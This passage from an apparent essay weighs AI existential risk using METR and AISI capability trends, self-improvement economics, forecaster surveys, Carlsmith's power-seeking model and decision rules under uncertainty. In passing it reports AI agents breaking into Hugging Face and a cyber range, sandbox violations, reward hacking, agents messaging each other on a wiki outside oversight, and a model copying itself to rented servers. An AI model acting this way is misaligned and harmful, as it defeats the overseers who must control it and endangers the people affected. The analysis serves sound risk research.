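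In this scenario, no single system has to meet all five conditions. The scale comes from many separate failures, the wars cause much of the physical harm, and no AI system has to survive without people or even have a plan. Hacking only has to trigger the final crisis, and a blackout of a few weeks might be enough if everything else had become fragile. This scenario is the strongest reason to think that today's hacking abilities could matter for existential risk before AI systems can do the things on RAND's list.

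The accumulative hypothesis still requires irreversibility, and Kasirzadeh defends this part least well. She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing Covid-19, which spread from one region across the world and disrupted economies everywhere. That explains how a collapse could become global but not why it would be permanent. The world recovered from the pandemic, and global connections helped to distribute the vaccines.

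Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that nobody could predict or track so many interacting disruptions. She answers that this complexity is realistic and calls for monitoring and computer simulations to test the hypothesis. Until somebody does that work, her story shows that such a collapse is conceivable but gives little idea of how likely it is.

A more modest claim, which doesn't require explaining how a collapse would happen, is that AI is an *existential risk factor*. This means something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, without being such a catastrophe itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might lead countries to build and use worse weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that AI was already a risk factor when they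 wrote, before AI agents could do much hacking. An AI arms race, for instance, could make countries less willing to cooperate and more willing to neglect safety.

Hacking could add to this risk directly. If a nuclear power found an intruder in its military networks during a crisis, it might be unable to tell whether the intruder was stealing information or preparing an attack. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor* calls for more attention to the intersection of AI and weapons as destructive as nuclear ones.

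The size of the effect is the product of two probabilities:

Added risk = Δw × e

Here Δw is how much AI raises the probability of a great-power war, and e is the probability that such a war would lead to an existential catastrophe. If Δw were half a percentage point and e were 1%, the added risk would be 1 in 20,000. A $100 billion precaution that halves the risk would pay for itself at a risk of 1 in 40,000, and this risk is twice that. Nobody has measured either Δw or e, and e may be much lower than 1%, since RAND found that even a full nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could rebuild.

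AI might also lower the risk of war, for example by helping governments check whether others are keeping their promises about weapons, or it might help stop a pandemic. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen acknowledge that AI could be very useful against existential risks, but they do not try to estimate its overall effect. Their argument supports treating today's AI as one possible cause of catastrophe among several, but it does not establish whether AI makes the world more or less likely to survive.

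## What today's systems show about later ones

No AI system today could meet all the conditions for an existential catastrophe, but the best argument for concern doesn't depend on current systems being that capable. In August 1939, Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs, six years before anyone built one. They had laboratory evidence that a nuclear chain reaction was probably possible, and they feared that Germany would build a bomb first.

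The argument that AI poses an existential risk depends on two claims. The first is that today's systems are evidence that much more capable ones will follow soon. The second is that those systems will arrive before people have built defences against them. On this view, the Hugging Face break-in matters mainly because of what a model several generations later might do in the same position.

The physicists, though, knew how much energy a splitting uranium atom releases, so they could work out from theory why a bomb would be so destructive. People who forecast AI mostly lack such a theory and extrapolate from past trends.

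### How fast the scores are rising

The best-known trend is the growth in METR's 50% time horizon. METR (2026) finds that it doubled about every 7 months over 2019–2025, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. Among models released since 2024, it doubled every 89 days, or grew about 17-fold a year.

| Measure | Models covered | Rate of growth |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 50% time horizon | 2019–2025 | Doubles every 196 days (about 7 months) |
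| METR, 50% time horizon | Since 2023 | Doubles every 131 days |
| METR, 50% time horizon | Since 2024 | Doubles every 89 days |
| METR, 80% time horizon, as AISI calculates it | Since late 2024 | Doubles every 4 to 4.2 months |
| AISI, 80% time horizon for hacking | Late 2024 to February 2026 | Doubles every 4.7 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Since 2024 | Rises 14 to 15 points a year |

These rates also depend on the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on METR's older set of tasks and 131 days on its newer set. The newer set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made progress over the same period look faster. In March 2026, after publishing the figure of 89 days, METR also corrected a mistake in its calculations.

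In later estimates, AISI gets 4.2 months from METR's data, or 4 months when it includes Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives about 4 months.

AISI tracks hacking separately, using self-contained tasks such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website. In November 2025 it estimated a doubling time of 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

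AISI may not find out from these tasks, because few of them are still hard for the best models. Only six take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task, compared with the 100 million it allows on its cyber ranges.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes it, finds that the best score has risen by 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. It rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. By this measure, progress has been fast but has hardly accelerated in the past year.

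### From two days of work to a month

If a time horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the time it takes to grow from one length to another is

Time needed = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(target / start)

In March 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more. Going from 16 hours to a working month, about 167 hours, would take about 3.4 doublings.

| Doubling time | Time needed | Date reached |
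|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | January 2027 |
| 4 months | 14 months | May 2027 |
| 7 months | 24 months | March 2028 |

The starting figure is uncertain because it depends on a handful of long tasks. METR's confidence interval runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. A working month is 4.3 doublings from the bottom of that range and 1.6 from the top, so with a 4-month doubling time, AI systems could reach month-long tasks in 6 to 17 months.

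GPT-6 Astra came out about six months after METR evaluated Mythos Preview, so it offers a rough check on the growth rate. Starting from Mythos Preview's 16 hours, a 7-month doubling time would give 29 hours, a 4-month one 45 and an 89-day one about 66. METR's November update puts Astra at about a working week, which is closest to the 4-month trend. But METR mostly estimated the human times for its new tasks rather than measuring them, so this check can't rule out the other two trends.

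Errors in estimates of how long tasks take people affect the trend less than they affect any single model's result. If every task takes people 2.3 times as long as METR estimates, the doubling time stays the same, and the date when models reach a given task length moves earlier by 1.2 doublings, or about five months on the 4-month trend.

The required success rate makes more difference. Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, which is 5.7 doublings short of a working month. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 4 months, models would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time in about February 2028, nine months after they could complete them half the time.

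All these dates assume exponential growth. METR chose an exponential curve because it fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. METR has seen no sign of slowing, but the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential. Small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of where such a curve will level off, so the data cannot rule out a ceiling not far above today's models.

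### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Growth could also become faster than exponential if AI systems take over the research that improves them, as I. J. Good suggested in 1965. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, and the figure is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. But the company has found no sustained twofold acceleration.

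These two findings are consistent. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, Claude would have to do half the work. The remaining human work also becomes a bottleneck, and The Decoder reports that this has already happened with code review at Anthropic. The calculation leaves out that Claude can also run experiments nobody would otherwise have had time for.

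Todd similarly concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI was making researchers more productive, but probably not by enough to explain how good Mythos Preview was. In an internal survey of 18 researchers at Anthropic, only one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist.

How strong would the feedback have to be? Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define a *self-sustaining acceleration* as one in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if companies add no more staff or computing power. The feedback loop has three links:

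1. More capable AI makes researchers more productive. Call the strength of this link a.
2. More research effort produces better *algorithms*, the methods for training and running models. Call its strength b.
3. Better algorithms make AI more capable. Call its strength c.

The acceleration sustains itself if

a × b × c > 1

Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so Cunningham and colleagues set b at 1. They set c at 6.5, which means a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 15 points to the ECI. Then a has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra ECI point has to make AI research at least about 15% more productive. One point is roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

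The best available estimate is lower. Claude models gained 16 ECI points between February 2025 and Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies of software engineers did not clearly show that AI helped them. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Mythos Preview had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated the gain. A twofold gain would be only 4% per point.

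They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger. An average over 16 points can hide such an increase. For example, if the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the average over those eight would be 19% per point, above the threshold.

The threshold could also be higher than 15%. In July 2026 OpenAI said the share of its research computing used for coding with its own models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year but algorithms are still improving at the same rate, b is less than 1 and each point has to contribute more.

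Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the paper's co-authors, call the calculation "very loose" in a METR note (2026). They find none of the arguments against an acceleration overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Trend lines may not settle the matter either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which each improvement in AI can start to produce more than one further improvement before progress visibly speeds up. Progress can also be rapid without this, for instance because companies are spending more. The steady ECI trend is therefore only mild reassurance, and the faster growth METR has measured since 2024 is only weak evidence that AI is improving itself.

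### Reasons to expect slowing

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about existential risk, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". His argument concerns *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. Companies have expanded this stage greatly, which added little to the total computation while the stage was a small part of it. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a model's training computation, making it ten times bigger raises the total by 9%. Once it uses half, making it ten times bigger multiplies the total by 5.5. If much of the recent progress came from this expansion, that progress will be hard to repeat.

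Other inputs could also run short. AI researchers would need computing power to run experiments as well as to think, so a million of them might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. Some better algorithms also work only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues point out that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

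AI agents doing research may also use up the easy discoveries. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly clears the low branches, but this is little evidence of how it will do with the high ones. A burst of progress when companies first use such agents could therefore end quickly, though each new model may be able to make slightly harder discoveries.

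Yann LeCun calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He thinks a system that learns mainly from text lacks the understanding of the physical world that people and animals get from living in it. If he is right, the machines that might one day match people in everything will work differently, and we can learn little about them from today's models. This is a serious objection to extrapolating from ARC-AGI-3 to superintelligence, but a weaker one to extrapolating about hacking, since GPT-6.2 Astra took over the Zero Energy range without matching people in everything.

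Ramez Naam argues in a September 2026 essay that if AI were already speeding up its own development, charts of AI progress should be bending upwards by now, and most of them are not. The ECI supports his argument. His claim that agents were making no progress on OpenAI's real research tasks has held up less well, because their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October.

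Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because it sees no flattening yet. That is a weak reason, since growth on an S-shaped curve can flatten with little warning. But even if progress returned to the slower trend, the time horizon would still reach a month in 2028. Most of the arguments for a slowdown support only a delay of a few years, unless progress nearly stops.

### How earlier forecasts have done

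Forecasts have mostly underestimated how quickly AI hacking ability would improve. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said it had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer", according to Engadget. The Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that AISI kept raising its forecasts of hacking ability during the year, and the models still exceeded them.

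A forecast about reasoning without written working also underestimated progress. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that researchers using data up to April 2026 had expected models to reach a time horizon of 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra was probably close to that level five months later. Stanford HAI (2026), a university institute that publishes a yearly survey of AI, finds more generally that models reach top scores within months on tests designed to stay hard for years.

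Forecasts about broader abilities have more often overestimated the pace of progress. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI systems overtake the best human programmers in early 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year. So far, progress has been slower than in the scenario.

Anthropic told the American government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explains that this meant AI matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, and argues that such AI was unlikely to arrive so soon. A few months remain before the forecast period ends.

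The forecasts covered different kinds of task. AISI's range and the reasoning puzzles have clear goals and answers that a computer can check, whereas the work forecast by *AI 2027* and Anthropic requires good judgement about what is worth doing. Cunningham and colleagues likewise think a future self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow abilities that are easy to check, such as software and mathematics, than in broad ones.

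These few forecasts are not a fair sample, because the news usually covers only the tests that models pass early. But the pattern matches what agents do well and badly now, and it suggests that further surprises are likely to come sooner in hacking than in political strategy.

### What a trend in test scores can support

A trend supports a claim about a dangerous ability when it meets three conditions. The test must measure that ability or something very close to it. The best models must still fail some of the tasks, so that the test can measure further improvement. And the forecast must not extend much further ahead than the data go back. For example, METR's 89-day trend covers about two years, so it is a reasonable guide to 2027 but a poor one to 2035.

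| Claim about later models | How well the trends support it |
|---|---|
| They will break into better-protected networks that nobody is watching | Well. AISI has seen models solve successively harder ranges |
| They will do month-long software projects half the time | Fairly well, though the date is uncertain by a year or more |
| They will hide from a capable security team | Weakly. Few tests include defenders, and Astra was hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evasion |
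| They will make good strategic decisions without quick feedback | Weakly. METR has only a few such tasks |
| They will be able to keep running without people | Not at all. It depends on robots and factories that these tests do not cover |

Even a reliable trend in test scores does not show what score would be dangerous. Nobody knows what ECI score or time horizon a model would need to escape its developer permanently. AISI accepts that its results do not show when AI will reach any particular threshold. The comparison with 1939 fails here because no theory yet connects test scores to the harm a model could do.

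A record of failure offers little reassurance when the underlying skills are improving, because scores on a test that requires many steps in a row can stay flat for years and then rise almost all at once. For example, a forecast for GPT-6 Astra based on GPT-5.6 Sol's Zero Energy score from only two months earlier would have wrongly predicted another failure.

These trends are all in capability. A model's propensity to cause harm can fall while its capability rises, as may have happened between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, so a forecast that later models will be able to do more damage doesn't imply that they will try to. The capability trend may be enough to forecast more harm from misuse, however, because in those cases the intent comes from people.

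### Whether defences will be ready

AI models can also improve while defenses are being built. Suppose a water company needs two years to replace its old control equipment. If time horizons double every 4 months, models at the end of the project will have time horizons 64 times as long as those at the start. If they double every 7 months, the time horizons will be about 11 times as long. The company could finish on schedule with defenses designed for much less capable models than the ones attackers could then use.

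Restricting access to the best models gives defenders only a short head start. In 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind frontier models at hacking, and AISI has since found a narrower gap. On the recent trend, a 4-month lag equals one doubling. AISI warns that its finding does not show whether open-weight models will match the jump that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Defenders do not have to keep up with every doubling, though. Even a skilled attacker can't use a stolen password alone to enter a system that also requires a physical key. According to Mathur, AISI notes that real attackers still need to get into a network and then avoid or act faster than the people watching it. Peter Haigh of the NCSC thinks attacks like those on Zero Energy would be detectable, but Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports his warning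 that detection helps only if defenders react in time.

It is much harder to judge whether defences are improving fast enough than whether attacks are improving, because there seems to be no comparable trend line for defences. The shrinking supply of bugs in Firefox is encouraging, but Mozilla has a skilled security team and early access to the best models. AISI is adding active defences to its cyber ranges, which should show whether better attackers still succeed against them.

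## Deciding when the probability is uncertain

Nobody knows how to turn a test score into a probability of existential catastrophe, so any value for p relies on someone's judgement. In September 2026 Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate it". He added that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Whether such guesses should influence policy depends on how people make them and how much a decision would change if they were wrong.

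### What forecasters have estimated

The most thorough attempt so far was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were experts on a particular danger or *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions about the next year or two. They wrote forecasts, explained them and tried to change one another's minds. Some earned bonuses for persuasive explanations and for predicting what the others would say.

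Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, give the results for extinction caused by AI before 2100:

| | A quarter said less than | Median | A quarter said more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views during four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments.

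The two groups also differed in ways that had little to do with expertise. Commenters on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in the effective altruism community worry about AI. About half of the experts dropped out, so those who stayed may have found the subject unusually compelling.

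The wording of a question can change the estimates even more than who is asked. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction, those who answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, gave estimates about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this effect, but nobody had tested them.

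Later surveys asked somewhat different questions. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%. People who choose to attend an event on AI risk are not typical, and the same may be true to a lesser degree of people who answer surveys about it.

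Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a survey from May and June 2026, shortly before the attack on Hugging Face. Experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress is slow, and 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. Extinction should be less likely than these figures, because it is much harder to bring about than the death of one person in ten.

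Estimates for smaller disasters are even higher and are easy to mistake for estimates of extinction. For example, NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* reports a survey in which 272 experts estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause mass casualties or losses above $100 billion by 2030.

Many AI researchers have worries other than extinction. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 of them about their concerns, and Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that their answers did not match the headlines about doom. This is consistent with the 2023 survey, since a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about a more immediate problem.

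### What the short-range forecasts were worth

The tournament also included questions about the next few years, partly to find out whose long-range estimates deserved more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to have answers.

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress. On four measures, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts had given them 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought only 2.3% likely.

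This is only a weak reason to prefer the experts' 3% to the superforecasters' 0.38%. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both did no better than a simple forecast of no change. Forecasters' short-range accuracy was also unrelated to their estimates of long-term risk. The superforecasters' mistake about mathematics suggests that dangerous capabilities may arrive sooner than they thought, but it is much weaker evidence about whether those capabilities would lead to extinction.

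### The case against using these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should ignore all estimates of the probability that AI will cause extinction. They see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and think none of them works in this case.

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, whom statisticians call a *reference class*. For AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species and the Industrial Revolution as reference classes, but neither shows how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligent machine.

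Astronomers can also use theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a mass extinction, but thousands of smaller impacts show how frequency falls as size increases, and physics shows roughly how large an asteroid would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. No comparable theory exists for the technology and politics that AI risk depends on.

That leaves personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor use two imaginary forecasters, F and G, to show why a good record would not justify trusting a forecaster's judgement about rare events. F always gives an event its true probability. G does too, but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. They forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%.

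F is the better forecaster, but under the logarithmic scoring rule, each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better score. Under another common rule, they would each need about a trillion. Their forecasts differ on only one event in a hundred, and even there the expected difference in score is tiny. Luck over which events happen affects both totals far more.

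The number is so large partly because F and G never forecast the same events. If they did, most of the luck would affect them equally, and a rough calculation suggests that 100,000 forecasts would be enough, of which only the thousand or so about rare events would matter. G's forecasts would imply ten of those events, and about five would happen. So overestimates of rare events are easier to detect than the example suggests. But nobody has a record of a thousand forecasts about events comparable to human extinction, so Narayanan and Kapoor are still right that no one has demonstrated skill at forecasting them.

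They also think the estimates are probably too high, because people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear it are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a number near the top of their range.

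Their last, political objection is that a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and citing an expert estimate of 3% is not an explanation if the experts cannot say how they arrived at it.

### Why a decision needs some estimate

Price accepts that the probabilities in this debate are imprecise and contested, but says this is normal in risk management. The engineers who warned against launching *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Because doing nothing is also a choice, people have to decide using the best estimates experts can give.

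An official who calls a risk "negligible" without giving a number is still making a forecast, and listeners may take the word to mean anything from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor make this kind of forecast themselves when they say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that a restriction would increase it.

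They also decline to discuss why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof is on people who want to restrict others. That may be a good rule for a democracy, but it isn't evidence that the true probability is low.

Another reader pointed out that p in the break-even formula is the probability of catastrophe if nobody acts, whereas forecasters usually predict what will actually happen, including any precautions they expect. If forecasters were sure that engineers would deflect an approaching asteroid, they would put the risk near zero, but it would be a terrible mistake for a government to cancel the mission because of that estimate. Some participants in the 2026 survey doubted that an AI catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first. Their estimates are therefore too low to use as p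 when deciding whether to pass those laws.

A bare estimate of 3% is hard to criticise or improve, so it helps to ask for the reasoning behind it. If someone breaks the estimate into steps, a reader can see which ones the evidence supports.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in a 2021 report on *power-seeking* AI, meaning AI that tries to gain or keep power in ways its makers did not intend. He estimated the chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

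| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their own situation | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do great damage | 65% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
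| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to about 10%, though *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay that builds on his model, could not find which steps he had changed.

Planning, tool use and hacking mainly affect the first two steps, and Carlsmith's estimates of 65% and 80% for those steps now look too low. Step 1 requires systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power, not at everything. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) points out that present AI improves at objectives people have set. He doubts that this process could produce a new theory like general relativity or keep improving itself without human help, but step 1 doesn't require either.

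Even if we treat steps 1 and 2 as certain, the product rises only to 9.9%, so capability evidence of this kind can at most roughly double Carlsmith's original estimate. The rest of the estimate depends on whether developers can train systems that don't seek power (step 3), how systems behave in use (step 4) and whether people can stop them (step 5).

Hacking ability also somewhat affects step 5, because a better hacker is harder to stop. Raising that step's probability from 40% to 60% would bring the total to about 15%. But people have stopped the agents in every incident so far, and nobody has tested a model against a good security team for long, so there is little evidence for such an increase.

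Splitting an event into steps can also bias the answer. People rarely give any step a probability near 100%, so adding steps tends to lower the product. The essay includes a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk. They answered questions much like Carlsmith's, but with no deadline and on the assumption that human-level AI would arrive. The product of their average answers was 18.7%, while their direct estimates of the whole probability averaged 23.2%. Carlsmith's steps also leave out other routes to catastrophe, such as a dictator who uses an obedient AI.

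The essay argues the opposite, that averages make the risk look higher than it probably is. All the steps have to happen, so one unlikely step makes the result unlikely. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, which gives step 3 a probability of 1%, or hard, which gives it a probability of 80%. If steps 1 and 2 are certain, the total risk is about 0.25% if alignment is easy and about 20% if it is hard. The average is about 10%, which is not the risk in either case.

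After allowing for this kind of uncertainty throughout, the essay's best estimate of the risk is 1.6%, and it concludes that the risk is more likely than not under 3%. But 10% is still the right number to use in the example for someone who has to decide today without knowing whether alignment is easy, just as a bet that pays $20 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails is worth about $10, although it never pays $10.

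### How much one incident should change an estimate

New evidence should change a credence only to the extent that it was more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. Statisticians express this as a *likelihood ratio*:

New odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true / chance of the evidence if it is false)

Carlsmith gives step 3, that alignment is hard, a probability of 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. Suppose something like the Hugging Face attack had a 60% chance of happening by now if alignment is hard, and a 30% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the attack doubles the odds to 4 to 3 and raises the probability to 57%. If steps 1 and 2 are certain, Carlsmith's total then rises from 9.9% to 14.1%.

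The 30% could easily be too low. Hindustan Times quotes an interview in which Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, says companies train their models on too many automatically graded tasks to check each one for loopholes, so models get rewarded for cheating. If she is right, an attack was quite likely even if the problem has a straightforward solution. If the chance of an attack in that case was 50% rather than 30%, the ratio falls to 1.2, step 3 rises only to 44%, and the total is 11%.

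Good news lowers the probability in the same way. Sandbox violations fell between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. If that fall was twice as likely in a world where alignment is manageable as in one where it isn't, it would completely cancel the increase from the first calculation. But if the newer model was just better at recognising tests, the fall was likely in both worlds, and the ratio is closer to 1.

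Counting similar incidents separately can give them too much weight. Reuters reported in September that other OpenAI agents had been exchanging messages on a German-language wiki since May. If the same training method caused both these exchanges and the Hugging Face attack, the exchanges add little new information about whether alignment is hard, and doubling the odds again would be a mistake.

A single incident also cannot settle the disagreement between the tournament's two groups. Moving from 0.38% to 3% requires a likelihood ratio of about 8 for extinction. In the example where step 3 has a ratio of 2, the ratio for the whole catastrophe is only about 1.5, because the later steps would still have to happen.

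### What the estimates imply for the four precautions

The disagreement matters less for many decisions than it seems to. The next table compares the four precautions priced earlier, at $1 million per life, with three of the tournament's estimates: the superforecasters' median, the AI experts' median and the figure that a quarter of AI experts exceeded.

| Precaution | Probability needed | At 0.38% | At 3% | At 12% |
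|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion, removes 50% of the risk | 0.0025% | Worth it | Worth it | Worth it |
| $100 billion, removes 1% | 0.125% | Worth it | Worth it | Worth it |
| $10 trillion, removes 50% | 0.25% | Worth it | Worth it | Worth it |
| $10 trillion, removes 1% | 12.5% | Not worth it | Not worth it | Not worth it |

Two people whose estimates differ by a factor of 30 should therefore make the same choice about all four. This is the best answer to the claim that the estimates are too unreliable to use, because an estimate only has to show which side of the threshold p is on.

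The agreement has limits. A superforecaster who puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 should buy only the first precaution. At the $10 million per life that American policymakers use, the last precaution is worth buying at any probability above 1.25%, including both 3% and 12%. Nobody knows how to buy a 50% reduction in the risk for $10 trillion, let alone $100 billion, so doubts about r could easily matter more than doubts about p.

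The estimates do lead to different choices about delay. By the earlier calculation, a one-year delay that removes 10% of the risk is worth its cost, about $30 trillion in delayed medical benefits, only if p is above 3.75%. The delay is clearly worthwhile at 12%, but it isn't worth its cost at 3% or 0.38%.

### Choosing when the estimates disagree

One response is to average the estimates, but the conclusion depends on the type of average. The ordinary average of 0.38%, 3% and 12% is 5.1%, which supports the delay. The geometric average, the cube root of their product, is 2.4%, which does not.

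The ordinary average is right if we think one of the three estimates is correct and each is equally likely to be. However, high estimates have the most influence on it. If the lowest estimate fell from 0.38% to 0.0038%, the ordinary average would hardly change, while the geometric average would drop to about 0.5%. The geometric average compares estimates by their ratios, which seems natural for small probabilities, but it lets one very confident sceptic pull the result down. Neither method corrects a bias that all the forecasters share.

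Another option is to keep the whole range of 0.38% to 12% and act only when every value in it supports the same choice. This reflects the uncertainty and works well for the four precautions. It doesn't settle whether to delay, which in practice usually means the delay doesn't happen.

A cautious person might instead try to avoid the largest possible mistake. Refusing the delay gives up a net benefit of $66 trillion if p is 12%, while accepting it wastes $27 trillion if p is 0.38%. Refusing is the larger possible mistake, so this rule supports the delay. The rule is a more sensible form of precaution than trying only to avoid the worst outcome, which is to pay for the delay and go extinct anyway. Avoiding that outcome would mean never paying for any precaution that could fail.

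All these results assume that a year's delay removes 10% of the risk. If it removes only 1%, the delay is worthwhile only when p exceeds 37.5%, and every rule that gives an answer rejects it. Evidence about what researchers could achieve in an extra year would therefore be more useful than another survey about p.

People can also set a limit on the risk they will tolerate and compare the danger with it. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), most of the national security experts surveyed thought the risk of AI causing a catastrophe matched or exceeded the most they would accept for the sake of leading the world in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban on superintelligence, supported the survey. Such a limit is easy to state, but someone still has to judge whether the risk exceeds it.

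### Measures that work across many futures

Some measures are worth taking at almost any estimate of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk from AI is negligible. Faster software updates are one example, since they also protect against human criminals. The reader who said that uncertainty cuts both ways added that policies should also be good enough if the risk is high, and that a measure nobody could object to may be too weak for that.

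Engineers and military planners have methods for making decisions when nobody trusts the forecasts. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) apply them to AI in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They object to the usual approach of ranking dangers by likelihood and preparing for the worst ones. For example, pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country's plans did not allow for a disease, such as Covid-19, that people without symptoms could spread.

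Their alternative is to write a varied set of scenarios and ask what a government would need to be able to do in each. In one scenario, an unreleased model copies itself to rented computers. The government would need to know who would detect this, which agency would be in charge and what legal power that agency would have to order a shutdown. The government can answer these questions without knowing how likely the scenario is.

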